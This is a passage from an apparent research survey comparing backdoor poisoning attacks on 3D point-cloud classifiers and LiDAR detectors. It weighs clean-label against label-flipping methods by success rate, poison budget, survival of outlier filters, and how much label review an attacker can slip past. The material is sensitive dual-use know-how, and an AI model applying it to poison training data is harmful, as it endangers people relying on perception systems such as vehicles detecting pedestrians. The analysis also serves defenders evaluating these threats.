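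| *Mirage* | 0.5% of frames | A pedestrian or cyclist reported as a car | 73% | Not reported |

The attacks can't be reliably ranked by the "Result" column, because their budgets and measures of success differ and only PointNCBW has the unpoisoned-model control. *Mirage* also differs in attacking a detector, which can miss an object entirely, an error with no equivalent in a classifier.

PointNCBW comes closest to matching label flipping. It avoids the 1/K limit by altering shapes from all the other classes. At the same 1% poison rate, it scores 82.1% on PointNet, compared with 80.8% for IRBA and 68.8% for the rotation. Wei and colleagues describe it as on par with label-flipping methods, but they score it on the easier task of making the model miss keyboards. The label-flipping sphere sends 99.8% of triggered inputs to "toilet", so it presumably makes the model miss nearly all triggered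 keyboards too, and would lead PointNCBW by about 18 points on that task.

Tian and colleagues don't compare MorphNet with a label-flipping baseline, so their results can't show how much success the attack loses by keeping true labels. A useful test would be to apply the same deformations to shapes from other classes, relabel them as the target class, and train the same network at the same poison rate.

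For LiDAR detectors, Parsons and Li do not compare *Mirage* with attacks that change annotations because, they say, the comparison would not be controlled. The experimental settings and the goals both differ. According to their survey, earlier LiDAR backdoors make objects disappear or distort their boxes, but none turns an object into a chosen class. There is therefore no label-flipping result to compare with the 73%. Testing *Mirage*'s cluster on pedestrians relabeled as cars, with the same number of altered frames, would provide one.

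Research on images suggests that the loss isn't inevitable. *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on defending image classifiers, describes clean-label attacks as stealthier but less successful than attacks that change labels. However, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, cites clean-label work that achieved high success at very small poison rates with only limited knowledge of the target class. No published point-cloud attack has matched this in an experiment with a chosen target class and an unpoisoned model as a control.

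### What label flipping achieves now

Label-flipping attacks already had success rates close to 100% in 2021, so researchers have since mostly tried to match that with fewer poisoned samples or less fragile triggers. Bian and colleagues lowered the poison rate to 2% and tested five networks on three datasets. PointBA's sphere trigger still had a success rate of 99.8 to 100%. Their own attack, iBA, ranged from 81.3 to 100%. Its lowest results were on PointNet, and it reached at least 98.8% on the other four networks.

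Ning and colleagues' label-flipping attack shifts the extra values stored with some of the points, such as surface direction or reflection intensity, without changing any coordinates. At a 5% poison rate, it had a success rate of 94.4 to 100% on six networks, including two transformers. One of their datasets contains individual objects from KITTI's LiDAR scans, so label flipping also works on real sensor data. PointCBA's published results cover only CAD shapes and don't include either transformer.

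Shan, Lian and Wang (2025) use the smallest budgets, in *One-to-N Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Spherical Trigger*. They train one model to recognise spheres in four positions, each tied to its own target class. A total poison rate of 1%, shared among the four classes, gave a mean ASR of 94.4 to 100% across three networks and three datasets. They exclude target-class shapes from the count, so correct recognition can't inflate the ASR.

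They then reduced the total to 0.3% on PointNet. The mean ASR stayed above 50% in every setting and reached about 90% in some. On ModelNet10, 0.3% is about 12 altered shapes, or three per target class. PointCBA altered about 54 bathtubs on the same dataset to reach an ASR of 23.1%, though it attacked PointNet++.

These figures slightly overstate the attack's success because Shan and colleagues kept the version of each model with the highest sum of clean accuracy and ASR, whereas a victim would choose by clean accuracy alone. In the example they give, choosing by clean accuracy lowers the mean ASR from 95.6% to 94.2%.

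The attack by Shan and colleagues also has several targets, so it can be roughly compared with MorphNet. MorphNet poisons 30% of the training shapes across 40 classes, so the deformation for an average class appears on about 0.75% of the training shapes. Shan and colleagues poisoned 0.25% per class and reached 94.4% success with PointNet on ModelNet40, compared with 82.4% for MorphNet. Label flipping was therefore more successful with a third of the poison per target, although their model had only four backdoors to learn, which is easier than learning MorphNet's 40.

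A victim who filters outliers changes the comparison considerably:

| Attack | Labels | Network and dataset | ASR without filter | ASR with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointBA's sphere | Flipped | PointNet, KITTI objects | 99.91% | 0.03% |
| Ning and colleagues' shifted values | Flipped | PointNet, KITTI objects | 98.68% | 99.16% |
| PointBA's sphere | Flipped | DGCNN, ModelNet10 | 100% | 0.0% |
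| iBA | Flipped | DGCNN, ModelNet10 | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| MorphNet, two losses | True | PointNet, ModelNet40 | 82.4% | 5.6% |
| MorphNet, three losses | True | PointNet, ModelNet40 | 62.8% | 17.7% |

Filter settings and trigger sizes differ, so small differences between rows mean little. Flipping labels doesn't help when the filter removes the trigger sphere, so PointBA's near-perfect score overstates the threat to a model that uses this kind of filtering. But label-flipping attackers now have triggers that survive filtering, while MorphNet loses most of its success. PointNCBW also survived the filter it was tested against, and has the strongest clean-label result under filtering, though on an easier measure of success.

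Ning and colleagues combined outlier removal with rotation, scaling, shifting, random deletion of points and noise. Their attack kept an ASR of 99.57%, compared with 4.47% for the sphere and 21.56% for IRBA. This preprocessing also lowered clean accuracy by about six points.

### When a 50% success rate is enough

An ASR of 50% means that the trigger works on about half of the test objects, not on half of the attempts with each object. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same cloud, so resubmitting a chair on which the trigger failed won't help the attacker, but trying a different chair might. If the outcomes for three objects were independent, the trigger would work on at least one of them 87.5% of the time.

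An attacker who can query the model beforehand, or who has a copy of it, can find out which objects the trigger works on and use only those. If any object will do, a 50% ASR is then nearly as useful as 100%. But a 50% ASR is a serious handicap for an attacker who needs one particular object misclassified and can't test in advance, especially if a failed attempt would expose the backdoor.

A vehicle scans the same pedestrian many times as it approaches, which complicates this further. A detector that fails on every other scan might still give the vehicle enough correct detections to track the person. One that fails on every scan of half the pedestrians would be much more dangerous. Both could have an ASR of 50%. The published rates count objects in single clouds or frames, so they don't separate the two cases.

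Dataset owners need the least success, since PointNCBW's ownership test can work with a rate of 40% or lower.

An attacker choosing between the two attacks must also consider whether the poison will reach training. Suppose a label check catches flipped labels with probability c and always passes true ones. Using the averages from the first table, the expected success is (1 − c) × 98.8% for label flipping and 58.0% for PointCBA, so PointCBA has the higher expected success when c is above about 0.41. If the victim rejects the data after finding a single wrong label, PointCBA is the better choice, because at a 5% poison rate a reviewer who checks 100 random labels will almost certainly find one.

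But the label-flipping attacker can also use less poison. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, the same check finds a wrong label only 26% of the time. Shan and colleagues report an ASR of 50 to 90% at this rate, so the expected success is between 37% and 67%, a range that includes PointCBA's 58%. A reviewer who checked 1,000 labels would find a wrong one 95% of the time, and the expected success of label flipping would fall below 5%. The lower ASR of a clean-label attack is therefore worth accepting if the victim checks labels thoroughly, but not necessarily if the victim checks only a few.
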